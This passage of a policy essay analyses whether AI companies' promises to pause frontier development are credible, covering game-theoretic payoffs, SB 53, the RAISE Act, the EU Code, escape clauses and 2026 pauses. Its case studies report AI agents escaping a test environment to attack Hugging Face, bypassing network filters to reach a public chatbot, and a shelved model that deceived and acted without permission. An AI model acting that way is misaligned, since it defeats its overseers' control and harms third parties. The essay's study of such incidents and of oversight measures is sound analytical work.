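The parties can also agree to cancel a contract, which was the weakness of the house-buyer's bet in Schelling's example. Suppose the company would gain 6 points by starting the run but would then owe the university 10. If the contract works, the company never starts the run and the university gets nothing. Both would be better off if the company paid the university 3 points to cancel the contract. The promise holds only if the university cares enough about the pause to refuse any offer below 6.

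American courts also generally refuse to enforce an agreed payment far above a reasonable estimate of the other party's loss. A university might struggle to show that an early training run had cost it $5 billion. A rival could more easily show a loss, but a contract between rivals to hold back their products raises the antitrust problem Felstead describes.

### What the law requires

New York's RAISE Act, as the New York State Senate (2026) amended it, closely follows California's law. Both apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The table compares them with the EU Code.

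| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Enforcement of the underlying rules from 2 August 2026 |
| Duty when a framework changes | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Same | Record how and why it changed; give the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days |
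| Who can enforce it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Consequence of not following the framework | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, measures can include a recall of the model |
| Duty to stop | Only if the company's framework contains one | Same | Proceed only if the company finds the risks acceptable |

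California law requires a company to keep a promise to pause for as long as the promise is in its framework. But the law doesn't require the company to make such a promise or stop it from removing one. The company must justify a material change but doesn't need approval for it. It has 30 days to publish the new text, so it might try to change the rule, release the model and publish its justification afterwards. The attorney general could argue that the published version still applied until then.

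The EU Code comes closer to a duty to stop. A company that signs it may continue developing, selling or using a model only if the risks are acceptable. The company sets its own test for acceptable risk, but it must justify the test to the AI Office and include a safety margin. For the main risks, it must also define measurable levels of danger, including at least one that its model has not reached. It could still loosen the test before a release, though the AI Office would soon see the change and the reasons for it. The company could also leave the Code, because companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). So none of the three prevents a company from withdrawing a promise to pause.

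The American fines are also tiny compared with what a large company could gain. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. It takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine for a violation, roughly every eight minutes. Even if a court treated each day of a breach as a new violation, the maximum fine would be about half a per cent of the company's revenue. The bad publicity from a court ruling might harm the company more than the fine.

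An early dispute over SB 53 concerned OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused the company of violating the law by breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The group could publicise the alleged breach, but only the attorney general could sue for the penalty.

The federal government could undo the state laws. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, according to the law firm DWT's analysis, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). DWT thinks California's and New York's laws could be prime targets. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a company's contract with the federal government.

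### What companies have promised about stopping

Because the state laws mostly hold companies to their own frameworks, a vague framework leaves little to enforce. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them on 65 criteria, including whether the company had a clear policy to halt development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. No company scored more than 50 per cent on this criterion. The four that reached 50 per cent had all left gaps:

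| Company | Commitment | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Halt further development at its "Critical" level | Does not cover withdrawing models already in use |
| Anthropic | Pause training of more capable models | Weaker wording about deployment |
| Meta | Stop development if safeguards fail | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" the threat |
| xAI | "May temporarily fully shut down" a system | Optional, and only for "material and unjustifiable" risks |

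The other eight companies scored 25 per cent or less. Stelling and colleagues assessed what the documents promised, not what the companies did, and acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. Anthropic's score is also out of date, because the company replaced its policy two months later.

Legal penalties could make frameworks even vaguer. If a company can be penalised for breaking a commitment, its lawyers have a reason to replace "will" with "may". Zhu's data show no sign of this so far. Weakenings made up 78 per cent of changes to existing commitments in revisions before SB 53 took effect and 72 per cent in revisions after. But the data cover only three pairs of versions before and five after, too few to rule out an effect.

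### The Challenger waivers

A rule can stop working even if nobody changes its wording. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because hot gas escaped past rubber seals called O-rings in a booster rocket joint. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, found that since 1982 NASA had classed the seals as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

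In July 1985, engineers found that a secondary seal in a space shuttle booster had eroded on an earlier flight, a sign that the primary seal had failed. NASA responded with a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone resolved the problem or waived the constraint. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, imposed these constraints and regularly waived them, and the shuttle kept flying.

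Mulloy's superiors could have objected, but according to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the Commission found that Jesse Moore, the senior official in charge of the final readiness review, did not know about the constraints or the waivers. None of the paperwork for the chain of reviews mentioned them. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, objected to flying in such cold weather. The Commission found that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference between NASA and the company.

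The constraint could have worked if Mulloy had needed Moore's approval to waive it. Instead, Mulloy could lift it on his own while under pressure to keep to a schedule, and his superiors were unlikely to notice. An AI company's pause rule would have the same weakness if the executive responsible for releasing a model could also approve exceptions to the rule.

Zhu draws on structural secrecy, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's explanation of the launch decision. When work is highly specialised, no single part of an organisation sees all the departures from its rules. Zhu thinks this may explain why changelogs omit so many changes, but not why they omit weakenings more often than improvements. Other sociologists have described organisations that show outsiders a formal commitment while acting differently in private, and Zhu thinks their account fits the pattern better.

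### A promise that only embarrasses

A promise too weak to force a pause can still lead a company to take less demanding safety measures. Suppose a company would lose 3 points through embarrassment if people noticed that it had missed a public safety target, and there is a 70 per cent chance that they would notice. Its expected loss from missing the target is 2.1 points. It will therefore give up 2 points to meet the target with better filters, but it won't give up 6 points to hold back a model.

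Anthropic's experience fits this pattern. Its old policy helped get the classifiers built, but the company withdrew the pause commitment before it became burdensome. Karnofsky says one of the policies' original aims, pushing companies to work urgently on safeguards, required only targets that would be embarrassing to miss, not ironclad commitments.

A weak promise does harm when people mistake it for a strong one. If B believes that A would lose 10 points by breaking its promise, but A would lose only 3, B may slow down and then watch A go ahead. After that, even a company whose promise is binding will find it harder to convince B. Officials may put off a law, and recruits may turn down other jobs, because they think companies have already bound themselves.

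A company can avoid most of this harm by calling a weak promise a target and stating who can change it, how quickly and with whose approval. Staff can still hold the company to the target, and journalists can still report when the company misses it. The company gives up the chance that a rival will slow down in response, but a rival that understood how weak the promise was would not have slowed down anyway.

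## Promises with conditions and escape clauses

Company A can make its promise to pause conditional on company B slowing down. If B slows down, A pauses and scores 8, the same as under an unconditional promise. If B races, A does not pause and scores 3, the same as if it had promised nothing, instead of the 0 it would get by pausing alone.

### A promise to match

The table shows A's score under each policy.

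| A's policy | B would slow for a company it expects to pause | B races regardless | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Unconditional promise | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Conditional promise | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |

If p is again the chance that B responds, the conditional promise averages 8p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 5p. That is more than 3 whenever p is above zero, whereas the unconditional promise averaged more than 3 only when p was above 37.5 per cent.

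A conditional promise can also persuade a rival to slow down when an unconditional one would not. In the prisoner's dilemma, B scored 3 if both companies went slowly, 1 if both raced and 4 if it raced alone. If A promises to go slowly whatever B does, B will race and score 4. If A instead promises to go slowly if B does, and threatens to race if B races, B will go slowly, because it scores 3 that way and only 1 by racing.

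### What matching requires

A has to find out what B has done before deciding, and will sometimes be wrong. Suppose A misreads B's choice with probability e, whichever choice B makes. If B slows, it scores 3 when A sees this and 0 when A races by mistake, an average of 3(1 − e). If B races, it scores 4 when A pauses by mistake and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 3e. Slowing is better for B only if e is below one in three.

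AI companies probably can't watch each other that well. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of the leading companies signed an open letter, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. For now, A can see that B has postponed a product, but without inspectors it can't see how much research B is doing in the meantime.

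The condition also has to be precise. In August, OpenAI held back its largest training run and continued with smaller ones. If Anthropic had promised to pause when OpenAI slowed down, its managers could have argued that this did or didn't count. A has to choose which rivals the condition names. If it names five and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of slowing down, the chance that all five do is only 33 per cent. With two rivals it is 64 per cent, but then more companies may keep racing while A is paused.

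Finally, A has to keep its word once B has slowed, so it must still expect to lose more than 2 points by breaking the promise. The condition makes this harder, because A can claim that B hasn't really slowed. A 3-point penalty is normally enough. But if people believe A's excuse half the time, the expected penalty is only 1.5 points, and A breaks the promise.

Two companies can each promise to pause if the other does and still both keep racing, because neither breaks its promise while the other races. They can avoid this by setting a date. For example, if both have signed by 1 February, both stop on 1 March.

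### An exit at a price

If a promise depends on B's behaviour, someone has to establish what B did. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), the political economist Susanne Lohmann describes an arrangement that relies on a cost instead.

Lohmann starts from the inflation problem that Kydland and Prescott identified. A government can reduce this problem by handing monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, so that people expect low inflation. But this banker will do too little after a severe shock, when most people would accept some inflation to save jobs. Lohmann's model therefore allows the government to overrule the banker if it accepts a fixed penalty.

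The government would gain more than this cost by overruling the banker only in an extreme situation, so in ordinary times it leaves the banker alone. In an extreme situation, the banker expects to be overruled and gives way just far enough that overruling is not worth the cost, so in the model the government never does it. The best cost is above zero but finite. If overruling carried no cost, the government would do it whenever that was convenient, and the public would expect high inflation again. If overruling were impossible, the country would be stuck with the banker's policy in an emergency, much as Argentina was stuck with its currency board.

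The same idea can rescue one of the earlier promises, in which nine rivals in ten respond but a lone pause loses 50 points. That promise was worth only 2.2 points on average. Suppose A may cancel its pause by giving up 10 points. If B has slowed, cancelling would bring A 10 − 10 = 0 points instead of 8, so A keeps the promise. If B is racing, cancelling brings A 3 − 10 = −7 points instead of −50, so A cancels. This option raises the promise's average value to 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 7 = 6.5 points, and nobody has to prove to an adjudicator what B was doing.

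A price only measures how badly the company wants to get out of its promise. A company that expected 60 extra points of profit from a new model would pay the 10 even without an emergency. This is less of a problem in Lohmann's model, where the government shares the public's goals, so a large gain to the government means that the public needs the change. An AI company can profit from a change the public doesn't need, so it would be safer to require both a stated emergency and a price.

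A company's use of an escape clause should also be public. Embarrassment would be much of the penalty for using the clause, and a company avoids it if nobody notices. Rivals and officials need to know that the company has resumed development and why, so that they can dispute the reason or respond to the emergency.

### Who decides that the exception applies

In 2023 METR suggested an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead. Williams and Freund quote the clauses in Anthropic's first two policies, and 80,000 Hours describes a similar one that OpenAI adopted in 2025. The last row of the table covers Anthropic's current promise to delay development and release where necessary for safety, as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

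| Clause | When the company may go ahead | Who decides | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's suggestion, 2023 | Rivals are creating unacceptable risks and it has exhausted other ways to prevent them | The company | Tell staff, its board and state authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe |
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | An "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Anthropic, in consultation with governments | Make its case in public as far as possible |
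| Anthropic, version 2.0 | A rival has passed a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | Acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | It no longer believes that it has a significant lead | Anthropic | Get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if it argues that it adds little to existing danger |

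The first Anthropic clause barely weakened the promise. An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards would not have counted as an emergency of this kind, and Anthropic would have had to explain its use of the clause to governments. The clause also gave Anthropic no exception for the situation it came to fear most, in which ordinary competitors carried on while it paused.

METR's condition was easier to satisfy, but a company using the clause would have had to say that AI systems, including its own, posed an immediate risk of catastrophe, and accept responsibility for continuing. Few companies would say this to win a few months of sales. Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that he would now tone down this language, because he had overestimated how clearly tests would show whether models were dangerous. A company with ambiguous results couldn't honestly declare an immediate risk, but it could admit that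 it was unable to show its models were safe. That admission would be embarrassing enough to discourage companies from using the clause casually.

The clause in Anthropic's second version greatly weakened the promise. Several companies were only months apart, so one careless rival approaching the same threshold would have been enough to trigger the clause. Using it would have required little extra of Anthropic, which has urged the government to regulate AI anyway. Williams and Freund point out that the clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, even though the company presented them as unilateral.

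Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment suggests an even looser clause, which would let a company drop its commitments if someone who wasn't following them was close to building more capable models. Most leading companies could say this about someone today. OpenAI's clause is easier to check because it depends on a release, which outsiders can see, although they may disagree about whether the rival's safeguards are comparable.

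Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. Under version 3.0 of its policy, it starts from weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards where the cost is comparable, so a competitor can raise Anthropic's standards by improving its own first.

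The promise to delay while in the lead works somewhat like a promise to match what rivals do. If Anthropic's rivals slowed down, its lead would grow and it would have more reason to wait for safeguards. If they sped up, the lead would vanish, and so would the duty to delay. But whether the duty applies depends on how large Anthropic believes its lead is and how large a lead it considers significant. Rivals can't observe either, so they have little reason to slow down expecting Anthropic to wait. Since leads are short, the promise is unlikely to require a long delay. It can also lapse without an announcement if the company changes its mind about the competition.

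A company can avoid even a strict escape clause by editing the policy that contains it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Making the clause burdensome to use therefore works only if editing the policy is at least as burdensome. Publishing a marked-up copy helps a little by making edits visible. When Zhu compared versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the version history and changelog alone would have fully identified only three.

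### Stopping if everyone else stops

In March 2026 the group StopTheRace.ai announced a protest at several AI companies' offices, asking each company to promise to stop AI research if every other AI company in the world agreed to do the same. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, called the request reasonable in *Open Thread 424*. He thought the protest would do more to raise awareness than to bring about such a pause, because he considered a pause very unlikely.

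Mowshowitz wants Amodei to answer a question he credits to Alexander, which is whether Amodei would support a pause that included everyone. A plain answer would be informative even if the pause never happened. Amodei gives several reasons against pausing: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. A pause that included China would address only the first. If the other two are enough for him to reject such a pause, competition is not what prevents Anthropic from stopping.

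Alexander's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is about a similar confusion. A supporter keeps proposing a pause that the United States and China would both join and monitor, and an opponent keeps replying that China would win if America paused alone. The supporter is willing to discuss whether China would sign or cheat, but the two never get to those questions.

One chief executive, Demis Hassabis, came close to giving a plain answer in a January 2026 interview, when he ran Google DeepMind. Shapira plays the interview in *Special Report*, an episode of the podcast *Doom Debates*. The interviewer asked whether Hassabis would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause. "I think so," he said, adding that the coordination would be hard. But this was an opinion in an interview, and The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* reports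 that he stepped down in August. Shapira also complains that a policy lead at the company mocked the idea of a coordinated slowdown, leaving people to guess whether Hassabis had spoken for Google DeepMind. A written, board-approved policy would have settled that question and might have outlasted him.

Anthropic's June statement about a verified pause went further, but it was a prediction about the company's own behaviour, which is weaker than a promise.

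One objection to any such pledge, which also appears in the proposal for a board without shares, is that a company can't know in advance where it should stop. If every company stopped too soon, they would lose what researchers could have learned from larger models and gain little safety. The supporter in Alexander's dialogue partly answers this by proposing that the two countries agree on a red line that would start the pause and green lines that would let development resume. Drawing the lines would still take judgement, but the countries could do it together, before any company was close to crossing them. If a company pledged to accept the lines before they were drawn, it would in effect be committing only to negotiate.

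Karnofsky raises a different doubt, that the industry isn't in a prisoner's dilemma because some rivals would treat a pause as an opportunity. But a lone pause is an opportunity for rivals in a prisoner's dilemma too. His claim is a problem for conditional pledges only if these rivals would also refuse to stop when everyone else did. A company that thinks the danger is small might do so. If it scores 2 when everyone races and 1 when everyone stops, it prefers the race, so offering to stop if it does achieves nothing. A loses nothing by making the offer, but if A has promised to stop only when all its rivals do, this one company can keep the whole industry going unless a law or a government agreement stops it.

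### Pausing first and resuming if nobody follows

Companies can wait indefinitely for each other to pause, so some people want one company to go first. In the autumn of 2026 Scott Alexander criticised a strategy he called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes him as saying that its supporters believe companies worried about AI must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. Alexander supports a global pause but doubts it will happen. If it doesn't, he thinks that a good outcome will depend largely on having people who care about safety inside the leading companies, and that SURA would remove them. Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause is unlikely, but thinks moderate versions of SURA would probably help even without one.

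Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that Alexander attacked the weakest version of the idea. In Irving's version, a company stops training frontier models and perhaps also stops smaller-scale capabilities research. It moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if others don't follow. Irving argues that this may be easier than a conditional promise because the company can define the pause to suit its own teams. A conditional promise would commit it to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' actions, which companies seldom do.

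Suppose A loses 1 point if it tries a pause and B ignores it, so that it scores 2 instead of 3. If B responds, A still scores 8. If B were equally likely to respond to a trial pause and to a conditional promise, A should choose the promise. But B may find a real pause more convincing, because A is already giving something up. If B responds to the promise one time in five, A's average score is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4. If B responds to the trial pause half the time, A's average score is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.

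The difficulty is deciding when the trial has failed. If A gives up after six weeks, B may not have had time to change its plans, and a rival that only wants the lead can wait for A to resume. If A sets no limit, managers will disagree about whether a rival's vague expression of interest is a reason to continue the pause. A could reduce both problems by announcing at the start how long it will wait and what response would persuade it to wait longer. The plan for talks with China that Lifland supports follows a similar order.

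At least one AI company has said it would match a rival's unilateral step. The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that most of the slowdown proposals in September depended on companies working together and, to some extent, on regulation. But Amodei unilaterally committed Anthropic to letting in outside evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Giving evaluators desks and laptops costs far less than stopping a training run, so this is weak evidence that a rival would match a pause.

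### A conditional pledge by researchers

AI researchers could also make a conditional promise without waiting for their employers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, suggests that they sign a pledge to stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees of each leading company sign too. They could take leave, walk out, or keep working, but only on safety. The provisional list of companies is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

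A secure website would check where each person worked and keep the names secret until enough people had signed. Until then, it would publish the number of signatures at each company without naming the companies. This would protect people who were afraid to sign alone, and nobody would have to stop work until the others had committed too.

The choice of N matters a great deal. In the proposal's example, the public count shows 27 signatures at one company, 98 at another and 125 at a third. If these were the only companies and N were 50, nobody would walk out, even though 250 people had signed. If N were 25, all 250 would walk out, but losing 27 people might barely affect the first company. With seven companies on the list, a single one with too few signatures could block the pledge. Researchers in China might face government scrutiny as well as the loss of their jobs, so one open question in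 the proposal is whether a version without them would be worthwhile.

Signing could be risky even in the United States, where researchers who walked out might be fired and those on H-1B work visas would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. That risk would make a signature more convincing evidence of concern than signing an ordinary open letter. But a low count would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that researchers weren't worried, feared for their jobs or didn't trust the website. By its own account, the proposal has no completely safe way to verify a work email address without alerting the employer.

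The pledge also needs a way for people to withdraw, and the proposal would allow this if their circumstances changed, for instance if they moved to another company. The public count is meant to let signatories prepare as the total approaches N, but it would also show those who never intended to leave when to withdraw. To prevent this, the organisers could close withdrawals once the count reached, say, 90 per cent of N, except for people who had changed jobs.

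After the names became public, anyone who stayed at work would have to explain why to colleagues who had left. That might be a stronger penalty than a company faces for breaking a promise to the public. But the signatories would still struggle to tell whether someone at another company who claimed to have moved to safety work had stopped improving the next model.

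## How case-by-case judgement has worked in practice

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly stopped training or held back models, although neither had made a promise that clearly required it to. These decisions are the best evidence so far of what AI companies do when they rely mostly on judgement.

A company that uses judgement well considers all the evidence, including kinds that nobody thought to list in a rule. It stops when the danger warrants it, carries on when it doesn't, and publishes its reasons each time. It never has to pause because of a faulty test or wait for a safeguard it can't build. Publishing reasons also constrains the company somewhat, as a rule would, because a company that stopped after one accident has to explain why it carried on after a similar one.

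The record would support case-by-case judgement if companies stopped when they should have, without having promised to, even when they had a lot to lose. It would count against it if their standards slipped as the danger grew, or if they stopped only when they had little to lose. Anthropic made a costly decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022, before it had a safety framework. That is an early point in favour, though Amodei told TIME two years later that it was "not totally clear-cut".

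### OpenAI's August pause

In mid-July 2026 an agent based on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by barring its most capable models from any task in its research systems that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming Astra model had critical hacking abilities, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). OpenAI's statement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, gives the attack and the evidence about Astra as separate reasons for slowing down.

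During the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, OpenAI tightened security and attacked its own research systems to find weaknesses. Some Astra work met the new security requirements and went ahead, but Help Net Security reports that a significant number of tasks stayed suspended until OpenAI could move them to better-protected systems.

OpenAI said the new requirements had caused significant costs and delays to its research, but gave no figure for either. It estimated that its expanded monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. This extra computing continues after the pause ends, so it may be better evidence of commitment than the two-week pause.

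Outsiders can't check how long the slowdown lasted. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI would not say when the slowdown began or when it expected to return to its usual pace. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the decision came from judgement and how much from outside pressure. A week earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had written to the heads of the leading AI companies asking them to stop developing AI.

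### The September halt

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training was supposed to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, the model wrote code to query other search engines. That failed, but the model then found a gap in the network's filters and reached a public chatbot. India.com describes the incident in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*.

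OpenAI stopped that training run and decided never to resume training the model. It then halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped them from using tools. It said the halt would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and searched for others.

This is the best example of a company using its judgement to do more than a rule required. Under the procedures OpenAI had announced in August, staff who received a serious security alert were expected to pause the affected activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI could have followed that procedure by stopping one run and letting the others continue behind the same faulty filters. But it also searched more widely for weaknesses. It had left its research systems a few services with limited internet access, and its testing agents found vulnerabilities in almost all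 of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

A better rule could have produced the same result. OpenAI explained that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. A company could promise in advance that if a main assumption of a safety case fails, it will stop every run that relies on that case. OpenAI moved some way towards this during the halt. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but described full safety cases as an aspiration.

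Training restarted on 1 October after an 11-day pause, without access to the live internet. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company plans to keep that restriction until better safeguards justify loosening it, but hasn't said what those safeguards would have to achieve.

OpenAI says the halt set it back against competitors, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The August and September stops lasted 25 days in total. Losing all of that time would have used up a little over a quarter of a three-month lead, but the real loss was probably smaller because some work continued in August. The September halt dealt with a fault that engineers could find and fix within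 days, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do about a problem that might take years to solve.

### A shelved model and a hold on releases

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, while its training was still stopped. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI cites the decision as an example of holding a model back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

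Customers waited only until November for a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. OpenAI has not published what the delay cost. The decision is still meaningful because the company had already paid to develop the model and gave up sales it could have made almost immediately. But businesses don't want to buy an agent that deceives them or acts without permission, so a company that cared only about profit might have withdrawn the model too.

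Anthropic's hold has no fixed end date. In his November essay, Amodei said the company had postponed general release of new frontier models until it improved its systems for detecting and preventing misuse. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says this applies to some of its frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that models already on sale remain available and that Anthropic had updated its most capable ones, Mythos and Fable, in the preceding months.

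Amodei wrote of "costly delays" to both internal and external launches. The hold itself doesn't stop Anthropic from using a new model in its own research after the 14-day wait, so it limits sales more than the growth of capabilities. It probably cost the company little at first. The hold, like the company's training delay, will be better evidence of commitment if it lasts while rivals release better models.

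Governments forced some of the year's other stops. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These cases show what governments can require, but they are not evidence of good judgement by companies.

### Whether a policy required these steps

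OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would slow or stop systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, "as we have done before and as required per our preparedness framework". If the framework required the August pause, the pause is evidence about case-by-case judgement and also evidence that commitments work.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, allowed further development only of models whose risk was "high" or lower once safeguards were in place. The next version, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk from a model with Critical capabilities, even during development. Stelling and colleagues counted this version as a promise to halt development at the Critical level. But according to the commentary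 *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards that level would require. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that an internal safety group advises on whether safeguards are good enough, and management makes the final decision.

OpenAI therefore had a reason to stop in August, but no detailed standard for deciding when it could resume. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company admitted its framework was outdated and was preparing a new version during the pause.

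The table compares each decision with the closest existing rule.

| Decision | Closest existing rule | What the company had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| August pause | A model with Critical capabilities needs adequate safeguards during development | Whether Astra had reached that level, which safeguards were adequate and what work could continue |
| September halt | Pause the affected activity if staff can't quickly dismiss an alert | Whether to stop the other runs, and when to restart |
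| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Astra models must pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company | How much deception and unauthorised action was too much for a public release |
| Anthropic's hold on releases | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Whether to require better protections, and how much better |

The capability thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself. The framework lists undermining safeguards only as a subject for research, so no threshold covered the behaviour that worried OpenAI's researchers about GPT-6.1 Astra. This supports the argument for case-by-case judgement, because the company acted on a danger for which its main published rules set no threshold.

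The August pause supports a more mixed conclusion, because a rule helped to start it and OpenAI then used judgement to decide how far it should go. OpenAI had defined a Critical level before it had any evidence about Astra, so managers did not have to start by arguing about whether such hacking abilities mattered. None of these cases tests judgement in a company with no safety policy.

### Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop

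In his November essay, Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he believes AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The statement has no condition about rivals, which makes it stronger than Anthropic's June statement about a verified pause. But it depends entirely on what the company believes, and it doesn't specify a test for when to stop or who would decide.

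Evidence that building AI safely is impossible is hard to find, because if one method fails, another may still work. Amodei also argues that the danger depends heavily on developers' choices, so he can attribute an accident to a company's bad choices. A pattern of failures would be more persuasive. For example, the best alignment methods might keep getting worse as models became more capable, or companies might slow down for a year or two and make no progress on the main problems.

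Amodei has changed his mind in response to evidence before. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. Faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face persuaded him that companies should slow down. But the slowdown he supports lets training continue, and that is much easier for the head of an AI company to accept than stopping.

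An invented example shows how much the statement leaves to interpretation. Suppose Anthropic's leaders are 90 per cent confident that safe AI is possible, and then get several alarming results, each twice as likely if safe AI is impossible as if it is possible. After three results, their confidence falls to 53 per cent. They still think safe AI is more likely than not to be possible, so they could carry on without breaking their word, even though they see a 47 per cent chance that they are wrong. A fourth result lowers their confidence to 36 per cent. But if commercial pressure leads them to treat each result as only 1.2 times as likely if safe AI is impossible, it takes 13 results to bring their confidence below half.

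A company could also believe that safe AI is possible in principle but have no safe way to build its next model. Taken literally, the statement would not require it to stop then either. A more useful commitment would specify how confident the company must be that a particular model is safe, and who decides whether it has reached that level of confidence.

Anthropic would currently judge for itself whether to pause. Mowshowitz doubts that the company would notice a problem and stop, and sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks it can build AI safely. People who study the same evidence already disagree. Lifland, for example, doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence.

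Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's moral concerns conflict with his self-interest, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. To address such conflicts in general, Amodei proposes letting outside evaluators into AI companies, as regulators sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator could tell the public that Anthropic had ignored alarming evidence, but could not make the company stop.

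Amodei's best evidence of sincerity is that, by his account, Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it loses out in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't. Anthropic gave up less in each of those decisions than it would by stopping for good. They make it more believable that Anthropic would accept a moderate loss, but give outsiders much less evidence about whether it would give up its main business.

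### What outsiders cannot see

Companies announce many of their pauses but rarely disclose that they considered pausing and carried on. If one company paused for four of its five serious warnings in a year and another paused for four of its 40, the public would see the same record for both.

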